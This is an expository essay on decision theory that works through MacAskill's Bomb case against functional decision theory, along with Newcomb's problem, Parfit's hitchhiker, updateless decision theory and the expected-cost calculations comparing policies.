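# The Bomb case in decision theory: should you take a box you can see will kill you?

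## Predictors, acts and policies

Bomb is a thought experiment that the philosopher William MacAskill published in 2019. It belongs to decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. The agent must take one of two boxes. One holds a bomb, which she can see and which will kill her if she takes that box. The other is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong put the bomb there because he expected her to take the empty box. The two standard theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, imply that she should pay the $100. MacAskill presented the case as an objection to a newer theory, functional decision theory, which seems to imply that she should take the box with the bomb.

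The reasoning behind that last answer comes from older puzzles about predictors, where giving up a sure gain seems much more sensible than it does in the Bomb case.

### Expected utility

All the theories in the dispute are versions of the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

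Suppose a student assigns a utility of 100 to passing an exam and −10 to an evening of study. She will pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she goes out instead. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and going out has 0.4 × 100 = 40, so she should study. Her choice changes how likely she is to pass, so it doesn't follow that she should go out just because going out would leave her 10 better off whether she passes or fails.

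The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the general formula:

EU(A) = U(O₁) · Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) · Cr(Sₙ)

Here act A leads to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, and so on. Cr is the agent's credence, or degree of belief. The formula works only if the states are independent of the act, which is why "passes" and "fails" were bad states to use for the student. The two standard theories differ over what "independent" means.

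Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires probabilistic independence, meaning that learning the agent has done the act must not change the probability of the state. This amounts to scoring each act by the utility she would expect if she learned that she had performed it. Causal decision theory (CDT) requires causal independence and scores each act by what it would bring about. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981), a classic statement of the causal approach, builds it on propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), an EDT agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility in the cases where the act is a. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a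 and left everything the act does not cause unchanged.

For the student, the two numbers are the same because studying and passing are correlated only to the extent that studying causes passing. The numbers differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the standard example. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he called "the most consequential party I have attended" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick published the problem in 1969. He gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and said only that the agent has enormous confidence in it. The version used here, which includes a figure, comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out the theory MacAskill attacked.

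An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would leave box A behind. She can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
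| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states some conditions that other writers tend to take for granted. The agent cares only about the money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. She will not play again, so she has no reputation to build. The predictor is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take two. His error rate, ε, is the probability that he is wrong about an agent of a given kind, here 0.01.

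An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would be 99% confident that it was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

Nothing a CDT agent does now can change what is in box B, so she uses the same probability p that it is full for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates because it does better in every state. The student also had a dominance argument, but her act could influence the states.

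In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the 1974 *Scientific American* column that Gardner handed over to him, Nozick pointed out that a defender of the dominance argument expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Of the first 148 readers' letters Nozick sorted, 89 were for one box and 37 for both, and the remaining 22 either proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up. Many of the one-boxers had noticed that the evidential argument works even if the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. If he is right with probability r, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever 1,000,000r is greater than 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, or when r is above 0.5005. Academics haven't agreed either, and in August 2026 Neal counted fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

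### Choosing an output

Functional decision theory (FDT) supports one-boxing for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to think of her way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and aims as inputs and returns a choice. An FDT agent considers what would happen if this function had a different output, whereas a CDT agent considers what would happen if her body did something else.

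Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stayed the same, so long as both were working. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. The same is true of an agent and a good predictor, because the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides. If her decision function gave a different output, his model almost always would too.

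So an FDT agent chooses the output that would have the best results if her decision function gave it wherever that function is computed, whether in her own head or in somebody else's model. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that box B is full is 0.99 if the output is "one box" and 0.01 if it is "two boxes". The expected utilities are $990,000 and $11,000 respectively, so she takes one box. She need not believe that her choice affects the past. But she must reason from a counterpossible, a supposition that something logically impossible is true, because a function cannot have an output other than the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account of how to do this.

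Those are the same two sums as in EDT, so a case where the theories disagree is useful. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and a high risk of cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual telling, an EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so the cancer does not subjunctively depend on her decision function's output, and she ignores the merely statistical correlation between smoking and cancer.

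Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT and closely related to it. Wei Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009, and the name came later. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output Y. The world is modelled as a program that runs S in one or more places. S evaluates what would follow from returning each possible Y on input X in all those places, including any where different but logically equivalent code replaces S, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. A predictor's model of the agent is one of those places, so in Newcomb's problem the output "one box" tends to go with a full box, and S returns it.

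### Acts and policies

Dai's proposal was "updateless" because it left out the usual response to evidence, in which an agent drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The algorithm can ignore programs that never run S on input X and do not depend on its output in any other way, because they make no difference to the comparison. But a possibility that the agent knows is not actual can still matter if what happens in it depends on what she does here.

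Dai's first example was the counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid after heads. She starts with $100, and the coin lands heads. If she updates on that, she compares $0 with $100 and keeps her money. Judged before the toss, and supposing the predictor makes no mistakes, an agent who would pay ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who would refuse has $100 either way. The UDT agent pays, even though she has seen the coin land heads.

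Acts and policies are different objects of choice. An act is what the agent does on one occasion, given what she then knows. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. For example, "pay if it lands heads" is a policy, and it exists before the toss. A problem's branches are the ways it can turn out, here heads and tails. A policy's prior expected utility is its expected utility across all the branches, calculated with the probabilities the agent held before she observed anything. The agent who refuses to pay is doing the best she can in the branch where she finds herself, while the one who pays is following the policy that had the highest prior expected utility.

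McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a form of UDT in which the choice of a policy is explicit. Before any input arrives, the algorithm goes through every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E runs over the ways the world might go and M(f, E) is the weight for E on the supposition that the agent implements f. Call the best mapping f\*. When the input X comes in, the algorithm returns f\*(X). That is the whole procedure, and McAllister notes that if the algorithm remembers f\* it never has to compute another expected utility.

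"Policy-level decision theory" here means any view on which an act is rational because it belongs to the policy that is best in advance. UDT is the clearest example. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT ranges over single outputs, each for a given observation, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies, and that the difference does not matter for the problems in their paper. A predictor detects a disposition, which is the standing fact that an agent would follow a certain policy.

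In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about the prediction before she chooses, so choosing an act is the same as choosing a policy. The two differ when she can see what is in the boxes before choosing.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

Nozick came close to the next case in his 1974 column, where he imagined that the far side of the second box was transparent and that somebody else had been staring into it for a week before the agent chose. This did not seem to him a significantly different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real* (2006), with the version in which both boxes are transparent and the agent herself can see inside. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if he predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

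She now knows what is in box B. Taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000, so a CDT agent takes both. An EDT agent does too, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what is in box B.

The FDT agent takes one box and leaves the $1,000 where it is. She does not deny that box B is full. But she is choosing the output of her decision function for the observation "both boxes full", and the predictor has modelled that output. If it were "take both", he would very probably have foreseen as much, and she would be looking at an empty box. In the policy form the sums are easy to lay out. There are two things she might see and two things she might do about each, which makes four policies:

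| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The first row is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. The third row, the policy of CDT and EDT agents, is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares write q for the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. They get $990,000 + $10q for the output "one box" and $10,010 + $990q for "two boxes". (They misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Setting q to 1 gives the first and third rows, and setting it to 0 gives the second and fourth.

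The exact wording of the predictor's rule affects what FDT recommends. In the version above, what the agent would do on seeing an empty box has no influence on the prediction, so an FDT agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a simpler rule in which the predictor fills the box if she expects the participant to one-box, with no mention of what the participant sees. As Schwarz reads FDT, an FDT agent then takes only that box, whether it is full or empty. If the agent sees that it is empty, she still gives up the $1,000 and gets nothing. A CDT agent takes both boxes in either case.

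### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the other case, which has no boxes, to Derek Parfit, citing the 1986 printing of his book *Reasons and Persons* (first published in 1984). An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If he does drive her to the city, should she pay him?

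A CDT agent does not pay, because she is already safe and would gain nothing by paying. An EDT agent does not pay either, because she already knows she is in the city and would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer. If they know themselves well enough, both can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver recognizes this 99 times in 100 and leaves them there. An FDT agent pays. Her decision in the city is the output that the driver was trying to predict in the desert, so she chooses the output that gets her the lift.

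If the driver's error rate is 1% for honest and dishonest passengers alike, the policy of paying has a prior expected utility of 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. The policy of not paying has 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000. The gap is $979,010, the same as the gap between the first and third rows of the table for the transparent boxes. The gaps match because adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert gives the transparent Newcomb problem. Arriving and paying becomes $1,000,000, arriving and keeping the money becomes $1,001,000, and being left behind becomes $1,000.

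Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this equivalence and use it in their argument that FDT agents end up richer. They say most people think it rational to take both transparent boxes, while many think it rational to pay the driver, although the two problems have the same structure. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories are told. The most vivid detail is the money left behind in one and death in the desert in the other. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be cheating someone who had just saved her life.

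## The Bomb case and its exact specification

MacAskill published the Bomb case in September 2019 in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a long LessWrong post directed at Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In Bomb, an agent dies because she follows the supposedly right policy, whereas Parfit's hitchhiker dies if she has the wrong one.

The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested that MacAskill write the post as a quick way to understand why many people on LessWrong took FDT seriously when academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill warned readers that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was not much of a decision theorist. The only public discussion of FDT by an academic he could point to was by Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Schwarz asked for major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper.

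Bomb is the first of several objections in MacAskill's post. Most of the others concern subjunctive dependence, especially how to tell whether two physical processes compute the same function. MacAskill thought a lot more work might answer those objections. He thought Bomb would remain a problem because any form of FDT would violate the principle behind it, that an agent certain of every outcome should choose the best one.

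### The case and the verdicts

An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one of them. Left contains a live bomb. If she takes Left, the bomb will go off and she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulated agent took Right, he put a bomb in Left, and if she took Left, he put nothing there. His failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, or 10⁻²⁴. He left a note explaining that he predicted she would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

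The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, but she knows that she will never meet another agent, and that nobody will have predicted her actions in any situation she faces later.

| | Left is empty (he predicted Left) | Left holds a bomb (he predicted Right) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | She lives and pays nothing | She burns to death |
| Take Right | She lives and pays $100 | She lives and pays $100 |

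Neither act dominates the other, whereas two-boxing dominates in Newcomb's problem. Left is $100 better if the Left box is empty, and Right is far better if it holds a bomb. But the agent can see whether the box is empty.

A CDT agent takes Right. The bomb is in Left whatever she does, so taking Left would kill her and taking Right would cost her $100. An EDT agent also takes Right, because learning that she had taken Left would mean learning that she was about to die.

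According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. She asks what would have happened if her decision function had returned "Left". The predictor's simulation ran the same function, so it would also have returned "Left", and the predictor would have left that box empty. She could then have taken it without paying. MacAskill found this recommendation less plausible than even the worst ones made by CDT and EDT. FDT's supporters accept that it recommends Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2021, agrees that the answer "can only be left-boxing".

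### Which escapes the details close

Most of the details that look incidental rule out an easy answer. Because the predictor is dead and nobody else is around, the agent has no social reason to stick to a policy. A hitchhiker who pays her driver may do so out of gratitude, honesty or concern for her reputation. The agent in Bomb owes nobody anything, and nobody will ever hear what she did. One commenter on MacAskill's post defended taking Left by comparing it to nuclear deterrence, where a country that would never strike back invites an attack. But a threat to strike back works on enemies who are still deciding whether to attack, whereas the predictor made his prediction long ago and will have no successor.

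Since there will be no more predictions, the agent can't justify taking Left as a way to remain the kind of agent predictors reward. The lack of future predictions matters less than it seems, because if she took Left she would die before collecting any rewards. It would matter more in a milder version, proposed by another commenter, in which a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb. She would survive the fine, and if enough predictors were still to come, she might sensibly accept the loss.

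Another commenter considered whether the agent might take neither box, disarm the bomb, or take Left and survive because the trigger failed. He also doubted that the last person in the universe could stay happy for long. MacAskill's wording excludes all of this, because the agent must take a box, the bomb is live, taking Left is certain to kill her, and she has a happy life to lose.

FDT and EDT disagree in this case because the lids are open. If the boxes were shut and there were no note, an EDT agent would take Left, because she would be almost certain that it was empty given that she took it (provided she would run a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death to save $100). A CDT agent's choice would depend on what she expected herself to do. If she were sure she would take Left, she would think it was empty and so have good reason to take it, but if she were sure she would take Right, she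 would expect a bomb in Left and avoid it. When they can see the bomb, both agents take Right.

The predictor's error rate has to be tiny but not zero. If he were often wrong, an FDT agent would take Right too, because even a firm disposition to take Left would often leave her facing a bomb. If he were never wrong, an agent who takes Left could never find a bomb there, and her defenders could reply that the case is impossible. Abram Demski, an FDT supporter who had commented on MacAskill's draft, pointed out this difficulty and said the case needs either some chance of failure or an account of how to reason about logically impossible decisions. With a failure rate of 10⁻²⁴, the agent's situation is possible but almost never arises.

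The simulation matters too. Elsewhere in the post, MacAskill imagines predictors who go by whether the agent is Scottish or English. He argues that FDT would treat that sort of link as a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent could then ignore the prediction and take Right. She can't do that if the predictor ran her own decision function. (The simulation also raises the question of whether she might be the simulated agent herself.)

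The note's purpose is less clear. Anyone who sees the bomb and knows the predictor's rule can infer that the predictor predicted Right. One commenter called the note "set-dressing" and said that glass windows in the boxes would do just as well. At most, the agent learns from the note that the bomb didn't get into Left by an accident unrelated to the prediction.

### What the description leaves open

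CDT and EDT agents don't need to know how the bomb got into the box, but an FDT agent does. In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski wrote that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he called the "construction". If MacAskill had described only a visible bomb in one box and a $100 charge on the other, with no predictor, the problem would be the same as Bomb for CDT and EDT but radically different for FDT. Readers found several gaps in MacAskill's account of the predictor, and such gaps can change what FDT recommends.

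One of them argued that a "helpful" note need not be true and that the agent can't question a dead predictor, so she should ignore the note and take Left, which is almost certain to be safe. This doesn't work, because MacAskill's description of the case includes a live bomb in Left, and the agent can see it. A dishonest note could mislead her only about why the bomb is there. If the predictor had predicted Left and planted a bomb anyway, he would have broken his own rule. A disposition to take Left would then have given her no protection, and she would have no reason to take Left. The disagreement between the theories depends on the predictor having followed his rule, whatever he wrote in the note.

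A more serious gap is that MacAskill never specifies what the simulated agent saw. Wei Dai raised this in the comments and worked through both possibilities. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, she would take it to save $100, as anyone would, and the predictor would leave the real box empty unless he made a mistake. An agent who sees a bomb can therefore conclude that he made one. How she responds to bombs had no influence on his prediction, so UDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the predictor was testing how the agent responds to one, so UDT recommends Left. Dai thought that only this version was a problem for UDT.

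Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, called the case "a bit underdefined" because the predictor both predicts the agent's choice and tells her the prediction. Armstrong thought she should take Left if the predictor simulated what she would do after reading that he predicted Right. If he didn't simulate her and she simply knows that he predicted Right, Armstrong thought she should take Right. He compared her to someone who wakes up halfway through Parfit's hitchhiker, after the driver has decided to save them.

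But whether the predictor used a simulation seems to matter less than the question he was trying to answer. A comment on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, replaces the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain, and the FDT argument for Left still works. If her decision function returns "Right", the predictor will discover this from her brain and put a bomb in Left, and if it returns "Left", he will leave Left empty.

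If the predictor simply predicts which box she will take, his task is circular, as another commenter on MacAskill's post noticed. Her choice may depend on whether she sees the note and the bomb, so he has to know whether she will see them before he can predict her choice. But whether she sees them depends on his prediction.

Listing the agent's possible policies makes the problem easier to see. She may find Left empty or find a bomb in it, and in either case she can take Left or Right, so she has four possible policies. The middle columns of the table give the prediction a simulation would produce, depending on what the simulated agent saw. The last column gives the forecasts that would come true if the predictor tried to forecast her actual choice and then filled the box by his rule.

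| If Left is empty | If Left holds a bomb | Prediction if the simulated agent saw an empty box | Prediction if the simulated agent saw a bomb | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | Left | Left | Left only |
| Take Left | Take Right | Left | Right | Left or Right |
| Take Right | Take Left | Right | Left | Neither |
| Take Right | Take Right | Right | Right | Right only |

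CDT and EDT agents take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. A predictor who forecasts their actual choice will therefore be right whichever box he names. If he forecasts Left, he leaves it empty and they take it. If he forecasts Right, he puts a bomb in Left and they avoid it. MacAskill gives no way of telling which forecast he would make, so we can't tell whether these agents usually pay $100 or nothing, which makes it hard to compare how well the theories do.

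An agent who takes Right if Left is empty and Left if it holds a bomb is the opposite case, because she makes every forecast wrong. She has no sensible reason to do this, but she shows that nobody could forecast every possible agent's actual choice with near-perfect accuracy while letting the agent see the forecast.

A comment on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* quantifies the same difficulty for notes. Let n be the probability that the predictor leaves a note, and t the probability that a note is true if he leaves one. An agent who does the opposite of whatever the note predicts will make him wrong at least n × t of the time. If his error rate is below 10⁻²⁴ for every agent, n × t must also be below 10⁻²⁴, so he can hardly ever leave a true note. The argument assumes that the error rate applies to such contrary agents. MacAskill may have meant it to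 apply only to the agent in his story, but he doesn't specify.

### Bomb\*

Yudkowsky and Soares's transparent Newcomb problem doesn't have this flaw, because what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full doesn't depend on whether she ever sees them full. Bomb\*, a July 2026 revision of MacAskill's case, has the same kind of prediction rule.

In Bomb\*, the agent is alone at home at the end of the universe, facing two transparent boxes. She sees a live bomb in Left and a glitter bomb in Right. Taking Right will cover her and her living room in glitter and leave her with hours of cleaning. The long-dead predictor predicted which box she would take in exactly this situation, seeing a bomb in Left. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted she would take Right, and nothing in it if he predicted she would take Left. His failure rate is still one in a trillion trillion, and she will still never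 meet another agent or face another prediction. There is no note, and his method of prediction is unspecified.

The circularity is gone, because the predictor can work out how the agent would respond to a bomb before he decides whether to plant one. Each policy now leads to a single prediction, the same one as when the simulated agent saw a bomb. He correctly predicts that even the contrary agent would take Left on seeing a bomb, so he leaves Left empty. She then takes Right, but this doesn't make his prediction wrong, because he made no prediction about what she would do if Left were empty.

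Only some of the predictor's mistakes can be detected. If he wrongly predicts Right, the agent sees a bomb in Left and takes Left anyway. If he wrongly predicts Left, she finds that box empty, and nobody learns that she would have taken Right if she had seen a bomb.

The glitter fixes a smaller oddity in the case. The last person in the universe has nobody to pay a hundred dollars to and little use for the money, but she would still find cleaning up glitter a nuisance.

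From here on, "Bomb" means the case with the prediction rule of Bomb\* and MacAskill's original price of $100. Using money makes the calculations easier, and the $100 stands for any small loss the agent would rather avoid. The prediction rule is also the one most favorable to MacAskill's objection. If the predictor had instead considered what she would do on seeing an empty Left box, all the theories would recommend Right when she sees a bomb in Left, and the objection would not arise. A rational agent takes Left if it is empty, so her policy depends only on what she would do if she saw a bomb there.

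## Why the policy of taking Left scores higher in advance

That leaves two policies to compare, and both take Left when it is empty. Call an agent a Left-taker if she would take Left even if she saw a bomb there, and a Right-taker if she would pay the $100 instead. MacAskill didn't work out how well each kind of agent does on average, so the arithmetic below is new. It uses his numbers plus D, the dollar value the agent puts on not burning to death, which he did not give.

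### The calculation

The predictor is wrong about either kind of agent with probability ε. He nearly always predicts a Left-taker correctly and leaves the Left box empty, so she takes it and pays nothing. With probability ε he mistakes her for a Right-taker and puts a bomb in Left, which she takes anyway and burns. Her policy's expected cost is therefore εD, where D is the cost of burning. A Right-taker nearly always finds a bomb in Left and pays $100 to take Right. With probability ε the predictor mistakes her for a Left-taker and leaves Left empty, so she takes it for free. Her policy's expected cost is 100(1 − ε).

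| If Left is empty | If Left holds a bomb | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | εD |
| Take Left | Take Right | 100(1 − ε) |
| Take Right | Take Right | 100 |
| Take Right | Take Left | 100(1 − ε) + εD |

Nobody has a reason to follow either of the last two policies, since turning down a free empty box only adds to the cost.

Being a Left-taker is cheaper if D is less than 100(1 − ε)/ε. At MacAskill's error rate of 10⁻²⁴, that limit is just under $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If D is $10 million, a Left-taker's expected loss is $10⁻¹⁷, and a Right-taker's is $100.

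Taking Left would still score higher with a far less accurate predictor. The two policies cost the same when the predictor's error rate ε is 100/(D + 100), which is about 1 in 100,000 if D is $10 million and about 1 in 10 million if D is $1 billion. If a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb, the break-even error rate is 1 in 11.

A CDT agent can accept all of these figures. If she could choose her disposition before the predictor studied her, she would choose to be a Left-taker, because that would cause him to leave Left empty. She objects only to taking Left once she can see the bomb in it.

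### If no sum of money makes up for the death

D can be finite even though most people would not agree to certain death by burning for any amount of money. The dead can't spend money, so no payment could make certain death a good deal for the person who dies, but that person may still risk death by driving across town to save $100. If the largest risk of burning she would accept to save $100 is p, then D is about 100/p. At MacAskill's error rate, taking Left is the worse policy only if p is below about 10⁻²⁴. A healthy adult with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of dying in any given second, which is some thirty trillion times as large as 10⁻²⁴.

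If she would refuse every such risk, however small, then D is infinite, and the policy of taking Left has an infinite expected loss at any error rate above zero. A theory that picks the best policy would then recommend Right, as CDT and EDT do, and the objection to FDT would disappear. But she would also have to give up everything she owned to remove a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning. Hardly anyone lives like that, and MacAskill's objection doesn't require such an agent.

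People are bad at thinking about such small risks, though. Another commenter on MacAskill's post imagined a button that gives whoever presses it $100 and a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter thought that most people wouldn't press it, and that Bomb makes FDT look bad by exploiting the same bias. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* provides some evidence for this kind of bias. It describes research in which the amount most people would pay to avoid an emotionally charged hazard changed little, even when the hazard's probability varied enormously.

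Difficulty reasoning about small probabilities may explain why some people would hesitate to become Left-takers, but it doesn't explain why they think an agent who sees the bomb in Left should take Right. Her probability of burning if she takes Left is 1, so she has no small probability to misjudge.

### If the predictor asks about an empty box

The calculation assumes that the predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If the agent in his simulation sees an empty Left box instead, she takes Left, so he puts a bomb there only if he makes a mistake. That happens with probability ε, whatever the real agent would do on seeing a bomb.

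She still needs a plan for that rare occasion. The expected cost is εD if she plans to take Left and 100ε if she plans to take Right. With D at $10 million and ε at 10⁻²⁴, that is $10⁻¹⁷ for Left and $10⁻²² for Right. Both are negligible, but Right is cheaper whenever burning is worse than losing $100. The best policy under all the theories is therefore to take Right on seeing a bomb.

### What a bomb is evidence of

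Now return to the version in which the predictor asks about a bomb. People often don't know how they would act in a crisis, so suppose that before looking in the box the agent gives probability λ to being a Left-taker. A Left-taker finds a bomb with probability ε, and a Right-taker finds one with probability 1 − ε. By Bayes' rule, once she has seen a bomb, the probability that she is a Left-taker is

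P(Left-taker | bomb) = λε / [λε + (1 − λ)(1 − ε)]

If she started out undecided, with λ = ½, this probability is exactly ε, or 10⁻²⁴. If she would have bet a million to one that she was a Left-taker, it is still only about 10⁻¹⁸. Even if she has planned for years to take Left, on seeing the bomb she should conclude that she will almost certainly take Right and pay the $100.

Readers of MacAskill's case imagine themselves looking at the bomb. Nearly everyone who sees it takes Right, as the predictor predicted.

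If she is completely certain that she is a Left-taker, then λ = 1 and the formula gives 1, so she must conclude that the predictor made a mistake about her. But she might then doubt that he was ever as good as she had heard. As a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out, someone who seems to have caught such a predictor in a mistake is more likely to have been misinformed about him. Suppose she had allowed a one in a billion chance that he just tosses a coin. If he does, a bomb is 50% likely, so after seeing one she should favor the coin toss over a rare mistake by about 500 trillion to 1.

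She can allow for this doubt in advance. If D is $10 million, a one in a billion chance that the predictor is just tossing a coin adds half a cent to the expected cost of being a Left-taker. That chance would have to reach about 1 in 50,000 for being a Right-taker to become the better policy. So the argument for Left doesn't require her to believe in an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, though she does have to be very confident in the predictor.

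### Whose error rate?

MacAskill says only that the predictor has "a failure rate of only 1 in a trillion trillion". This could be an average over everyone the predictor makes predictions about, and a low average isn't enough to make Left the better policy.

Let ε_L be the predictor's error rate for Left-takers and ε_R his error rate for Right-takers. If a fraction λ of his subjects are Left-takers, his average error rate is λε_L + (1 − λ)ε_R. The expected cost of being a Left-taker is ε_L × D, so the average matters to a Left-taker only to the extent that it limits ε_L.

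Suppose that only 1 in 10²⁰ of the predictor's subjects is a Left-taker and that he is never wrong about the others. He could be wrong about Left-takers once in 10,000 times and still have an average error rate of 10⁻²⁴. With D at $10 million, being a Left-taker would cost $1,000 in expectation, ten times as much as being a Right-taker. If Left-takers were rarer than 1 in 10²⁴, he wouldn't need any skill. He could put a bomb in Left for everybody, so that every Left-taker would burn, and his average error rate would still be as low as MacAskill says.

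The predictor's average failure rate across all subjects is low enough to favor the policy of taking Left if Left-takers are not too rare. With D at $10 million, they need only make up more than about 1 in 10¹⁹ of the subjects. But nobody says whom the predictor has studied, or whether any of them would take Left. Demski read the failure rate as applying to the agent who follows FDT's advice, and wrote that the problem "clearly stipulates" odds of a trillion trillion to one in the agent's favor. I use ε for the failure rate in that sense because it is the natural reading for an argument about policies, though it goes a little beyond MacAskill's wording.

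### A predictor who is never wrong

If ε = 0, being a Left-taker costs nothing and being a Right-taker costs $100. The predictor leaves Left empty for a Left-taker because she would take it even if she saw a bomb there, so she never has to act on that disposition.

Nate Soares thinks decisions work this way in general. He sets out the view in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, his exchange with an anonymous correspondent, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which developed FDT. In one of his examples, an agent can take either $1 or $100. She has been told that she will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. An EDT agent treats taking the $100 as a sign that she has been struck, so she takes the $1, which is consistent with what she was told. A CDT or FDT agent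 takes the $100 anyway, which shows that what she was told was false. Soares counts it in a theory's favor that following it makes some bad situations impossible.

His correspondent worried that the best plan might change once the agent had learned something. They were discussing a blackmail puzzle in which an agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: if there are no termites and she would pay on getting the letter, or if there are termites and she would not. The correspondent thought that the best plan at the outset was never to pay, but that once she had the letter, the best plan was to pay, because paying would mean her house had no termites.

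Soares replied that she should refuse even after receiving the letter. If the probability of termites is t, a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000t in expectation, and a policy of paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). Paying only determines whether the letter arrives when the house has termites or when it doesn't, and has no effect on the termites themselves.

The blackmail puzzle is weaker support for taking Left in Bomb than it seems, because a CDT agent also refuses to pay the blackmailer. Refusing is the best policy, and it also has the best effects once the letter has arrived. In Bomb, taking Left after seeing the bomb kills you, and the only reason to do it is that the policy scores higher in advance.

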